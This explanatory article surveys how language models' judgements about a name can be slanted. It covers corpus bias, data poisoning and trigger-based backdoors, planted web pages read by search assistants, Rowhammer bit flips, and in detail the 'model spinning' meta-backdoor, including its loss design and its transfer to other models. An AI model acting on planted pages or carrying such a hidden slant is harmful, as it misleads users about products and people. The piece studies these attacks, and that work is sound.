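# Steering what language models say about a name without biased training data, compared with data poisoning

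## How a model comes to favour or disfavour a name

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions about people, companies and products. Their answers often include a judgement, such as that one phone is the better buy or that a senator has a mixed record. The judgement mostly reflects what people have written about the name. But it can also come from someone tampering with the model or with the pages it reads, and some of that tampering works even for a name nobody has written about.

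*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up supplement, Ulvexa, in an example where a parent asks a chatbot whether it is safe for a child. There are no trials, reviews or forum complaints about Ulvexa. How a seller could still get the chatbot to recommend it depends on where the model's answers come from and which of those sources the seller can influence.

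### Where an answer comes from

A language model is, for the most part, a very long list of numbers called weights. Given the words so far, the weights determine which word the model is likely to produce next. Pre-training sets them. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, largely from the public web, and adjusts the weights over and over so that the model gets better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one). In symbols, training pushes up the sum

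Σ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and θ stands for the weights. The sum runs over whatever text the developer collected. If ten thousand pages praise a brand of vitamin, praise becomes a likelier continuation after that brand's name. Ulvexa adds no terms to the sum at all.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers written by people and human judgements of which of several answers is better. This changes the weights again. The developer then usually freezes the weights and deploys the model.

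The system prompt and retrieved text also shape an answer at that point, without changing the weights. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the user's question. Retrieved text reaches the model when it works as a search assistant, which searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds. The model receives the text of the results alongside the question. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that this creates a weakness, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel and the model can treat text on a web page as an instruction. Retrieved pages matter a great deal for Ulvexa because the weights hold no information about it.

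### Slants with and without slanted text

The most common slant is corpus bias, which a model picks up from its training text without any attacker being involved. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, and collected 19,200 answers. Brands in the most-searched fifth came up 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands: a brand with ten times the Google searches of another got 0.87 more mentions per hundred answers when the models could not search the web, and 0.89 more when they could.

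Popular brands may simply be better, so Monaco and colleagues tested the effect of the name alone. They took a real product page, changed only the names on it, and had four models rank it against four other pages. The page ranked 3.21 on average (1 is best) under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. A lesser-known real brand also beat the invented one, by 0.19 places, but a more popular brand did not do significantly better than the lesser-known one. A completely unfamiliar name therefore seems to hurt a page more than an obscure one.

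Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, got a far more lopsided result by making the products identical. They listed ten skincare products with the same rating, price, review count and description, one under a real brand and nine under invented ones. Three models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. But Chu and Hou estimate that in head-to-head tests, an invented brand would need a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. With specifications left equal, an invented brand won 73% of comparisons when given authority claims such as fabricated clinical evidence. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a page moved it by only 0.02 places, but their rewrites kept every fact, while Chu and Hou's added false claims. The seller of Ulvexa therefore starts at a disadvantage, but can improve the name's position with false evidence.

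NIST uses the term "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The seller might post glowing reviews of Ulvexa and hope that a developer collects them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that 250 documents were enough at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. However, the documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, not to express an opinion, so the study does not show how many documents it would take to make a model praise a supplement.

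Behaviour of that kind is called a backdoor. It stays hidden until the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because the testers don't know what to type. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal use, or people would notice. Someone who wants to slant answers about a name has a different problem, since the name itself is the trigger and members of the public must unknowingly set it off by asking an ordinary question. An unknown product suits this attacker well, because everyone the seller wants to reach will type "Ulvexa" but hardly anyone testing the model will think to try it.

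Corpus bias and poisoning with fake reviews both rely on text that already favours or disfavours the name. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack, model spinning, that needs no such text. Earlier work had produced biased models by fine-tuning them on a corpus that expressed the desired view, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov objected that no such corpus exists for an arbitrary name. They claimed that model spinning works on demand even for "names of emerging politicians, new products, etc." about which there is no training text. During training, a second model, such as one that scores text as positive or negative, grades the outputs, and these grades create the slant. The attacker still needs ordinary text to train on, such as news articles, but none of it has to praise anybody.

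They also argued that poisoning alone would not be enough. To bias a summarising model towards a new politician, an attacker would need flattering summaries of many articles. Writing them by hand takes a lot of work, and generating them automatically requires the slanted model that the attacker is trying to build. This second problem was harder to get around in 2021 than it is now, when an ordinary chatbot can write pages of promotional copy.

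*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making a small Llama model favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi. The first was fine-tuning on 300 biased examples. The second, changing 12 bits of the stored weights, had nearly as strong an effect without any biased examples, because a sentiment classifier guided the search for the right bits. Both brands are famous, though, and the experiment doesn't show that this would work for a name the model has not seen in training.

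### The planted page

The seller could put up a web page that calls Ulvexa safe and wait for a search assistant to find it. Like data poisoning, this requires slanted text to exist before the parent asks, but the model never trains on that text. The model receives it while composing its answer, and its weights don't change. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, whose study excludes training-time poisoning, a single planted page got into the answer 31% of the time.

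Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the word "poisoning" insufficient by itself because people apply it to pre-training data, the document collections that models search, stored memories and several other things. The Ulvexa page would also become data poisoning if a developer's crawler later collected it for the next model's training set. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, therefore count web content under two kinds of attack. They add that a person who posts text to poison a model does not know whether or when anyone will collect it.

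### Five positions an attacker can hold

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, controls and knows. In every case here, the attacker wants a language model to speak well of Ulvexa or badly of its competitor, but what the attacker controls varies a lot.

The operator runs the service, writes the system prompt, picks the model and can retrain or replace it. An employee acting alone can do some of this but must get past code review, audits and access restrictions. Outsiders have little evidence to work with. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a closed model can only test its behaviour from outside.

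A supplier provides model weights or training code that somebody else uses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered this route realistic because training is expensive, which pushes many organisations towards downloaded models and third-party code. The crudest version is a tampered copy of a popular model on a lookalike website. Users can detect the tampering by comparing the copy's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the one the original developer publishes. If the supplier is the original source, the hashes match even when the model is slanted. Inspecting the weights helps little, since nobody can yet clearly tell from them how a model will behave.

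A hardware attacker changes the model's weights in memory after training and does not interfere with the training itself. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who shares a cloud server with the model or can access a phone's memory. The attacker flips stored bits with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. They need a copy of the same weights to work out in advance which bits matter. A hash check before loading would not catch the flipped bits, because the file on disk is unchanged. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but has trouble with several at once.

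Someone who contributes training data controls a small part of the dataset and nothing else. They can add text by posting it in public. NIST describes another method, which works on datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The evidence remains in the dataset if the developer kept it, but finding it requires knowing what to look for, and it is hard to find in training sets that run to trillions of tokens.

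The web publisher has the least access of any attacker, controlling only some pages and relying on a search engine to list them. The publisher is also the most exposed, because in most of the successful attacks that Guerra and colleagues recorded, the answer linked to the planted page.

| Position | What the attacker must control | When the attacker acts | Slanted text needed? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
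| Operator | The system prompt, the choice of model, or the training | At any time, even between two answers | No; an instruction or a classifier can supply the slant | Internal logs and old prompts; outsiders see only answers |
| Supplier of weights or training code | The model file, or the code that trains it | Before the victim deploys the model | No for model spinning; yes for fine-tuning on a biased corpus | Altered weights; a hash mismatch if a clean original exists |
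| Intruder on the hardware | The memory that holds the running model, plus a copy of the weights for planning | After deployment | No | A few changed bits in memory; the file on disk stays intact |
| Contributor to training data | A small share of the training documents | Before or during training | Yes, to plant an opinion; the attacker can write it | The documents, if the developer kept them |
| Web publisher | One or more pages that a search assistant can find | Before the user asks; the model reads the page while answering | Yes; the attacker writes it, and no training on it is necessary | A public page, and usually a link in the answer |

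The fourth column does not show the difference in effort. The contributor and the publisher need slanted text, but they can produce it themselves, and for a made-up supplement, a page or a few hundred reviews is not much writing. They cannot control whether the text gets used, whereas the operator can and needs no such text.

An attacker can also combine positions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had a spun model write slanted summaries of news articles, added these to a training set, and found that a clean model fine-tuned on the mixture picked up some of the slant.

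## Measurements of what models know about rare and new names

If a model has read almost nothing about a name, it has little to set against whatever an attacker supplies. This is why Ulvexa looks like an easy target. The reasoning depends on two assumptions: that models know less about names they have seldom met, and that they accept outside claims more readily when they know less. Researchers have tested both, though usually in order to reduce false answers rather than to study attacks. (Model spinning may not depend on either, since there the attacker trains the slant into the weights.)

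A model can lack information about a name in different ways. A small manufacturer may appear in a dozen training documents out of billions, so a lie about it would contradict only a few true statements. A supplement launched last week appears in none, because the developer collected the training text earlier, so the model has learned nothing that would contradict a lie about it. Coca-Cola appears in an enormous number of documents, but none of them mentions a product recall announced this morning. Someone who invents a Coca-Cola recall has to add a new claim to the large amount the model has already learned about the name.

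### Names that appear rarely in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to a given fact. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of trivia questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that the model's lower scores on them aren't simply due to harder questions.

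To test whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had already done badly on them. Of the frequency studies, this one comes closest to an attacker's situation, since it changes the training text and measures the effect on answers. But it removed relevant documents rather than adding false ones, so it doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need to plant about a rare name.

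Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of fame that is easier to compute, the monthly views of a name's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed names, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right and a far smaller model got 15%, so size barely helped. Retrieved text helped more, and a model with 2.7 billion weights and a Wikipedia passage to read beat GPT-3 without one on these questions. On popular names, however, a misleading passage could make a large model do worse than it did from memory.

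Models have grown a great deal since then, and they know more, but the gap remains. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. For 16 models of published size, Smith and colleagues fitted the curve

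quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. By this fit, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by more than a thousand. The curve accounts for 60% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from S being a stand-in, since Smith and colleagues could not see what any of the models had trained on. Timing may matter as well: *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and which it later forgets.

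When models know very little about a name, they give common answers instead. For example, Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith on all 24 topics.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, though. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact to see whether it could supply the fact, then asked about the fact without that text. Given the text, Gemini 3 Pro supplied 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed. Of the facts it held, it could reliably answer questions about only 63.3% of the rare ones, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut this gap from 21 points to 12.5. A recent model may therefore hold more about an obscure company than a quick question suggests, and an attacker may have more to overcome. But every fact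 in this test came from Wikipedia, and many small companies and products have no page there.

A model may write less about an obscure name without being much less accurate. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least-documented entities and 39% of those about the best-documented, but the share of its statements that were correct was similar, at 76% and 79%.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that accuracy rises with the frequency of the thing a question asks about, and also with the frequency of the form of its name used in the question. A well-known company that rebrands could therefore become partly unfamiliar to models again.

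### Names the model has never seen

A model can't recall anything about a name coined after its training, but it might be able to tell that the name is new. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two small Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into recurring patterns. One pattern was active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, such as Michael Jordan, and another was active on names it couldn't recall facts about, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown or the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

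These patterns affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" pattern, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. The "unknown" pattern was also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training, though some of the titles may have been in the training text anyway.

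Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, got a similar result with a simpler method on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They wrote 64 pairs of questions that differ only in the name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the non-existent *Starlight Reverie*. Subtracting the average activations for the real names from those for the fictional names gives a direction r. They scaled r to length 1 and changed the activations x at a chosen layer to

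x′ = x + m·r

In the middle layers, a positive m made the model decline more often and a negative m made it decline less often. Directions computed from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests had some of the same effect, so part of r seems to represent a general tendency to decline.

According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, researchers found that Anthropic's Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default until "known entity" circuits overrode the refusal, sometimes incorrectly. If so, a half-recognised name could be riskier than an unknown one, because recognition would switch off the refusal without supplying any facts. An attacker might then benefit just by getting a name widely mentioned. This is speculation, since the experiments altered the model's activations directly, which requires access to the running model.

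How often a model fails to decline depends a lot on the question. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 names and terms out of pieces of real ones, including the medical-sounding "Clutterine" and "Airsicol", and kept only those that appear nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted any answer that didn't decline as a hallucination. Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated 6% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. The rates were 7% and 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 33% and 87% for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Some small models did far better, but they also tended to decline more questions about real things.

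A parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe for a child assumes that Ulvexa exists, and models guess more often when a question makes that kind of assumption. These guesses don't reliably favor the seller, because without steering, the model could just as easily describe Ulvexa as a weedkiller.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with rare real ones, with at most 15 matches in the document collection. Across models and question types, the rate of declining to answer about invented names correlated strongly with the rate for rare names (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common names (0.31). In practice, then, the small manufacturer with a dozen mentions is not much better off than the supplement with none.

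They noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often did decline, probably because the search found nothing. This is encouraging for names that don't exist, but less so for Ulvexa, because its seller can make sure the search finds something, as Guerra and colleagues did by planting pages.

### New claims about names the model already knows

A model trained on a lot of text about Coca-Cola may reject a document that reports an invented recall. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models accept false information that contradicts what they learned in training. It gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a document in which the answer had been altered. When GPT-4o had the right answer from memory, it still switched to the altered one 61% of the time. Claude Opus switched 31% of the time.

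Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its own answer before it read the document. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 points. This supports the idea that uncertain models are easier to steer, but the effect isn't large. The size of the document's error also mattered. GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg.

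The news questions are the most similar to the recall. One asked how many points the basketball player Paige Bueckers scored in a particular final. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without the article and 97% with the correct article. Knowing who Bueckers is doesn't help a model with a game missing from its training data, so knowing Coca-Cola well may not help it much with an announcement made this morning.

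Newer models adopt a false claim even more readily in the simplest setting. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and sorted the questions by how many Wikipedia views the name had. The table gives the share of answers that adopted the false claim for the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds. The last row comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

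| What came before the answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, obscure names | Claude Sonnet 4.6, famous names | GPT-5.5, obscure names | GPT-5.5, famous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence and the question | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| The model's own earlier answer, then the false sentence and the question | 95.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| The false sentence, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 11.8% | 0% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

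In the first row, fame made almost no difference because both models accepted nearly everything. It mattered once the model had committed to an answer, though hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction to rely on its own knowledge had a much bigger effect than fame. A company that runs a chatbot could put this instruction in the system prompt, but the model would then be of little use for questions about a product it doesn't know. The figures also slightly overstate how easily the models are misled. Claude got only 52% of the questions right without any document, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong.

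Jeripity Venkata's false sentence had no competing pages, whereas a search for Coca-Cola returns many pages that don't mention a recall. Wu and colleagues tested something like this by adding four related documents to the altered one. The rate at which models gave up a correct answer for the altered document's answer fell from 58% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 29% to 24% for Claude Opus. Fame may therefore protect a name mainly by filling the search results with other pages, which Ulvexa lacks, and less through what the model's weights store.

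Familiarity with a name does not make every model more resistant to false claims about it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Of these models, 17 were clearly more resistant to the false claim when the country was mentioned more frequently. Frequency had no effect in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may have learned even the rare countries firmly. This is plausible, since no country is as obscure as Ulvexa.

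Rephrasing the prompt, for instance to begin "Of course, the capital of", changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it, and a seller would presumably write such a passage. So none of these percentages carries over directly to an attack. The researchers also gave the model the false text themselves, whereas an attacker must first get a search assistant to find and select it. They asked about capitals, doses and film directors, which have a right answer that the model might have memorised. Whether a supplement is worth buying is partly a matter of opinion, and these experiments did not measure how easily a model adopts someone else's opinion.

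## Training experiments that add a bias without biased text

The experiments above tested whether a model adopts a false fact. Slanting an opinion is easier in one respect, because a text about a company can usually be summarised in a flattering or an unflattering way without getting anything wrong. Model spinning exploits this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted a model that, whenever a chosen name appears, still does its ordinary task acceptably, such as summarising or translating, but whose output also passes a test picked by the attacker. They call this test the meta-task. For example, it could require a summary to be positive or insulting.

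Earlier backdoors made a model output a fixed label or phrase, which would look out of place in most contexts. With spinning, the model's wording fits the input text. Spinning can't work on tasks with only one right answer, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, because any slant would make the output wrong.

Most of the experiments used BART, a summarising model with 140 million weights, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. XSum has 204,045 articles for training.

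### Ordinary articles with a new name

To spin BART in favour of Ulvexa, an attacker would need training articles that mention Ulvexa. None exist, so the attacker makes them from other articles. A program picks a name that occurs in both an article and its summary and replaces it everywhere with "Ulvexa". An article about a Scottish tyre company becomes an otherwise identical article about Ulvexa. The summary changes in the same way and stays as neutral as the BBC's original.

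Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried a cruder version that replaces a random word in the article with the name and leaves the summary unchanged. This makes the articles ungrammatical. The model also learns never to mention the name, because the name never appears in the summaries it trains on, whereas a seller presumably wants people to see it. The cruder version still made 60.5% of summaries positive, compared with 65.3% for the careful swap.

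### Pseudo-words

For positive spin, an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier trained to tell good Yelp reviews from bad ones rated BART's summaries. The classifier's weights stayed frozen, while training was meant to adjust BART's weights to raise the rating.

Using the rating to train BART is difficult. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the rating would change if a given weight changed very slightly. This only works if every step between the weight and the rating responds smoothly to small changes, and choosing a word doesn't. At each position in the summary, BART computes a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens and then picks one. A tiny change in the probabilities almost always leads to the same pick, so the rating stays the same and the gradient is zero. Occasionally the pick changes and the rating jumps, but a jump doesn't provide a usable gradient either.

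Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got around this by not picking a word during this part of training. The classifier begins by converting each token into a row of numbers, which it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. They multiplied BART's probabilities by this matrix. The result is an average of all the rows, weighted by how likely BART considers each token, and they call it a pseudo-word. In symbols, the classifier's output is

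φ(σ(θ(x)) × W)

where θ(x) stands for BART's raw scores for every token given the article x, σ turns the scores into probabilities, W is the classifier's embedding matrix, and φ is the rest of the classifier.

Suppose, as a toy case, that the vocabulary has only three words, and that the table holds a single number for each: +1 for "good", 0 for "plain" and −1 for "bad". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the pseudo-word is

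0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.1

After some training the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, and the pseudo-word would be +0.25. The pseudo-word reflects the change even though the most likely word is "plain" both before and after. A classifier given only the most likely word would have output 0 both times, leaving no signal to train on.

The toy case also shows that a better training score isn't enough for the attacker, because a model that always wrote its most likely word would still write "plain" until the probabilities shifted further. In the real classifier, each row has hundreds of numbers. The classifier processes the pseudo-words for the whole summary together, so it can respond to phrases as well as single words.

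The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens, as BART and the classifier do. The researchers also attacked a German-to-English translation model that shared only 23,283 of its 58,101 tokens with the classifier, and some content was lost in the conversion. Yan and colleagues later reused the pseudo-word step to choose which bits to flip in models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

### The four parts of the loss

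A model trained only to please the classifier would stop summarising and just write praise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore combined four goals in the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

ℓ = α·L₁ + (1 − α)·L₂ + (1/c)·[α·L₃ + (1 − α)·L₄]

| Part | Article it applies to | What raises the loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | Original | A summary unlike the human-written one | The model stays good at summarising |
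| L₂ | With the chosen name swapped in | A rating other than the one the attacker wants | The name sets off the slant |
| L₃ | With the chosen name swapped in | A summary unlike the human-written one with the name swapped in | Slanted summaries still fit the article |
| L₄ | Original | A rating other than the opposite of what the attacker wants | The slant doesn't spread to other names |

α balances summarising well against satisfying the classifier. In the summarising experiments, an existing algorithm set its value. Dividing L₃ and L₄ by c, which was 4 in the main runs, makes them count for less than the other two.

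L₄ is a strange way to protect ordinary articles, since it pushes their summaries towards negative rather than neutral. This did little harm with c at 4, where the share of positive summaries for articles without the name fell from 41.2% to 40.3%, but with c at 1 it fell to 21.7%. A publisher using that model would find that its summaries had become gloomier overall, which might lead someone to investigate.

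Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran the training without L₃ and L₄. The classifier then rated 99.5% of the summaries with the name as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one, fell from about 41 to 1.8. The classifier was rating text as positive even though it was worthless as a summary. This matters for all the results below, because the same classifier was used both to train the slant and to measure it.

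### Results on summaries, news text and translations

The researchers ran the same articles with and without the chosen name, usually "Bolshevik", and compared the outputs. Their proposed method for detecting spun models also uses this approach. The table compares the original model with the spun model on text that contains the name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. BLEU is a word-overlap score for translations.

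| Output and meta-task | Outputs that pass, original model | Outputs that pass, spun model | Quality, original to spun |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART summaries, positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 41.7 to 40.2 |
| BART summaries, toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | ROUGE-1 41.7 to 40.3 |
| BART summaries, implying "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | ROUGE-1 41.7 to 38.8 |
| GPT-2 news text, positive | 48.3% | 94.4% | Perplexity 26.3 to 29.4 |
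| German-to-English translations, chosen sentiment | 31.2% | 53.6% | BLEU 39.4 to 32.1 |
| Russian-to-English translations, chosen sentiment | 34.5% | 48.1% | BLEU 29.7 to 25.2 |

The "success" test used an entailment classifier, which judges whether one text supports another, to check whether the summary supported the word "success". When the researchers used "disaster" instead, the share that passed rose by 38.3 points, the largest gain for any summarising test. Negative spin raised the share of negative summaries by 14.8 points, to 73.6%. There was less room for an increase because the classifier already rated most BBC summaries as negative.

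In one example, a news article reports that a lion has escaped from a South African park and mentions that a lion killed a tourist at a different park the week before. The model with negative spin included the earlier attack in its summary. This detail is true and comes from the article, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the summary. The model with positive spin began its summary "A badass lion has escaped". That summary scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than the original model's, 48.5 against 47.6, even though its wording is clearly unsuitable for a news summary.

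ROUGE doesn't detect invented facts either. The positive summary of an article on politics in the Scottish town of Livingston described a strong sense of optimism on the banks of the River Clyde, a river the article never mentions. In their first paper on the attack, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) gave a business example. Without the chosen name, the model wrote that Michelin had bought a tyre-fitting firm for an undisclosed sum. With the name, it gave a price of £1.5 billion and said the aim was to raise annual sales by 20%. At least one of these summaries must be wrong, and the second could mislead an investor.

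GPT-2, which continues a text rather than summarising it, had the highest rate of positive outputs, but they were probably the least convincing. Its two published samples contain the word "fantastic" seven times, including "fantastic protection measures" in a story about a killing. The positive share of its text without the chosen name fell from 48.3% to 34.8%. The slant reduced accuracy more in translation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to the short texts, where changing a single word can alter the meaning. For example, the lion became "a disgraced lion".

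The effect of spinning also depended on the type of text. The share of positive summaries rose by 23.5 points for chat conversations but by only 2.5 points for Newsroom, a large collection from 38 news publishers. The attack changed summaries of unrelated patents far more than those of the patents it targeted, as the positive share fell by 39.3 points when the name was absent and rose by 8.1 points when it was present.

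Spinning often failed even in the main experiment, where the classifier rated about a third of the summaries with the name as negative. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is mainly because the effect depends on where the name appears in the article, which the attacker can't control once other people are using the model, and because some articles have no summary that is both coherent and positive. The model also sometimes wrote ungrammatical strings of positive words unrelated to the article.

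A more basic problem for a seller is that the classifier rates the whole summary, not its attitude to the name. "A badass lion" flatters the lion. If an article reported that doctors had saved a child who fell ill after taking Ulvexa, a cheerful summary about the doctors would be rated positive without helping the seller. The classifier also has only two labels, so it labels even a neutral sentence positive or negative. A gain of 24 points therefore doesn't mean that 24 more summaries in every hundred praise the name.

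Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that a classifier can supply a slant that no training text contains. Their evaluation included no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the slant would change anyone's mind about a product. They suggested user studies on whether people believe spun text and find it persuasive, and noted that even the effect of propaganda written by people is very hard to measure.

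### Which names work

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested whether spinning works best on names the model knows little about, which would leave new products especially exposed. They spun the summariser towards the positive for fifteen names. The real names are either "frequent", drawn from the 500 most common capitalised words or word pairs in XSum, or "rare", occurring there between 10 and 100 times. The invented names come from a list of joke names.

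| Type of name | Increase in positive summaries, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Frequent word | Twitter 28.3, Mercedes 28.9, Michael 28.5 |
| Frequent word pair | Crystal Palace 10.4, Prime Minister 10.7, United Nations 9.7 |
| Rare word | Studebaker 9.0, Minsky 11.3, Mozilla 29.5 |
| Rare word pair | Bale Group 27.5, Westminster Bank 10.8, David Attenborough 8.4 |
| Invented name | Mark De Man 26.8, Marsha Mellow 27.9, Sal Manilla 21.6 |

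Spinning worked well for the invented names, which supports the claim that it works for names nobody has written about. But it worked as well for Twitter as for any invented name, and much worse for Studebaker, so rarity alone does not predict success.

The length of the name doesn't explain the pattern either, since Bale Group gained 27.5 points and Minsky 11.3. The results fall into two clusters, with nothing between 11.3 and 21.6 points. The names with large gains also lost more accuracy, between 1.5 and 2.4 points of ROUGE-1, while the others lost less than one. Most of that smaller loss may have nothing to do with the slant, because putting an out-of-place name into an article lowered even the unspun model's score by 0.6 points, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported in the first paper. The algorithm that balances accuracy against slant may have reached a different balance in the two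 clusters, for reasons unrelated to the names. The researchers offer no explanation, and they published only one result for each name, so it is unclear whether Studebaker would do badly a second time.

"Rare" here also means rare in BBC articles. BART had already been trained on plenty of other text, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is not rare on the web. Even the joke names are made of familiar pieces like "Mark" and "Man". Ulvexa would be a harder test because it has no such pieces.

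Familiarity also probably matters less here than it did when researchers put false statements in front of a model, because the attacker's training data shows the model the name many times, however rarely it had seen the name before. This training teaches the model to change its tone when the name comes up in a text it is given, but teaches it no facts about the name. The bias may therefore not appear when a parent asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe, without supplying an article to summarise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected their method to carry over to question answering, but they didn't test it.

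### Passing the slant on to other models

Someone who downloads a spun model and uses it unchanged gets the full effect. But many organisations train a downloaded model further on their own data, which may weaken the slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how much of the slant remained after further training, using positive spin and the XSum dataset.

The bias survived least well when the victim downloaded a spun summariser and kept training it on clean articles. After 50,000 steps, 44.8% of summaries with the name were positive, only 3.6 points more than for an unattacked model. The bias survived slightly better when the victim started from an earlier stage. The researchers spun a general version of BART, which had learned to fill in missing words but not yet to summarise. They used a different set of news articles because they assumed an attacker wouldn't know the victim's data. After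 the victim had trained this model to summarise, the gain was 6.4 points. It also lost the most accuracy, with ROUGE-1 down 3.6 points, so a victim who compared it with a clean model might reject it.

The most effective method was to use the spun model to generate training data. It summarised XSum articles into which the researchers had inserted the name. They kept the 79,960 summaries that the classifier rated as positive and that scored at least 30 on ROUGE-1, and added them to the 204,045 original examples. A clean BART trained on the mixture produced positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the name appeared. This was a gain of 12.5 points, about half the gain from direct spinning. The attacker did not alter the victim's model or code.

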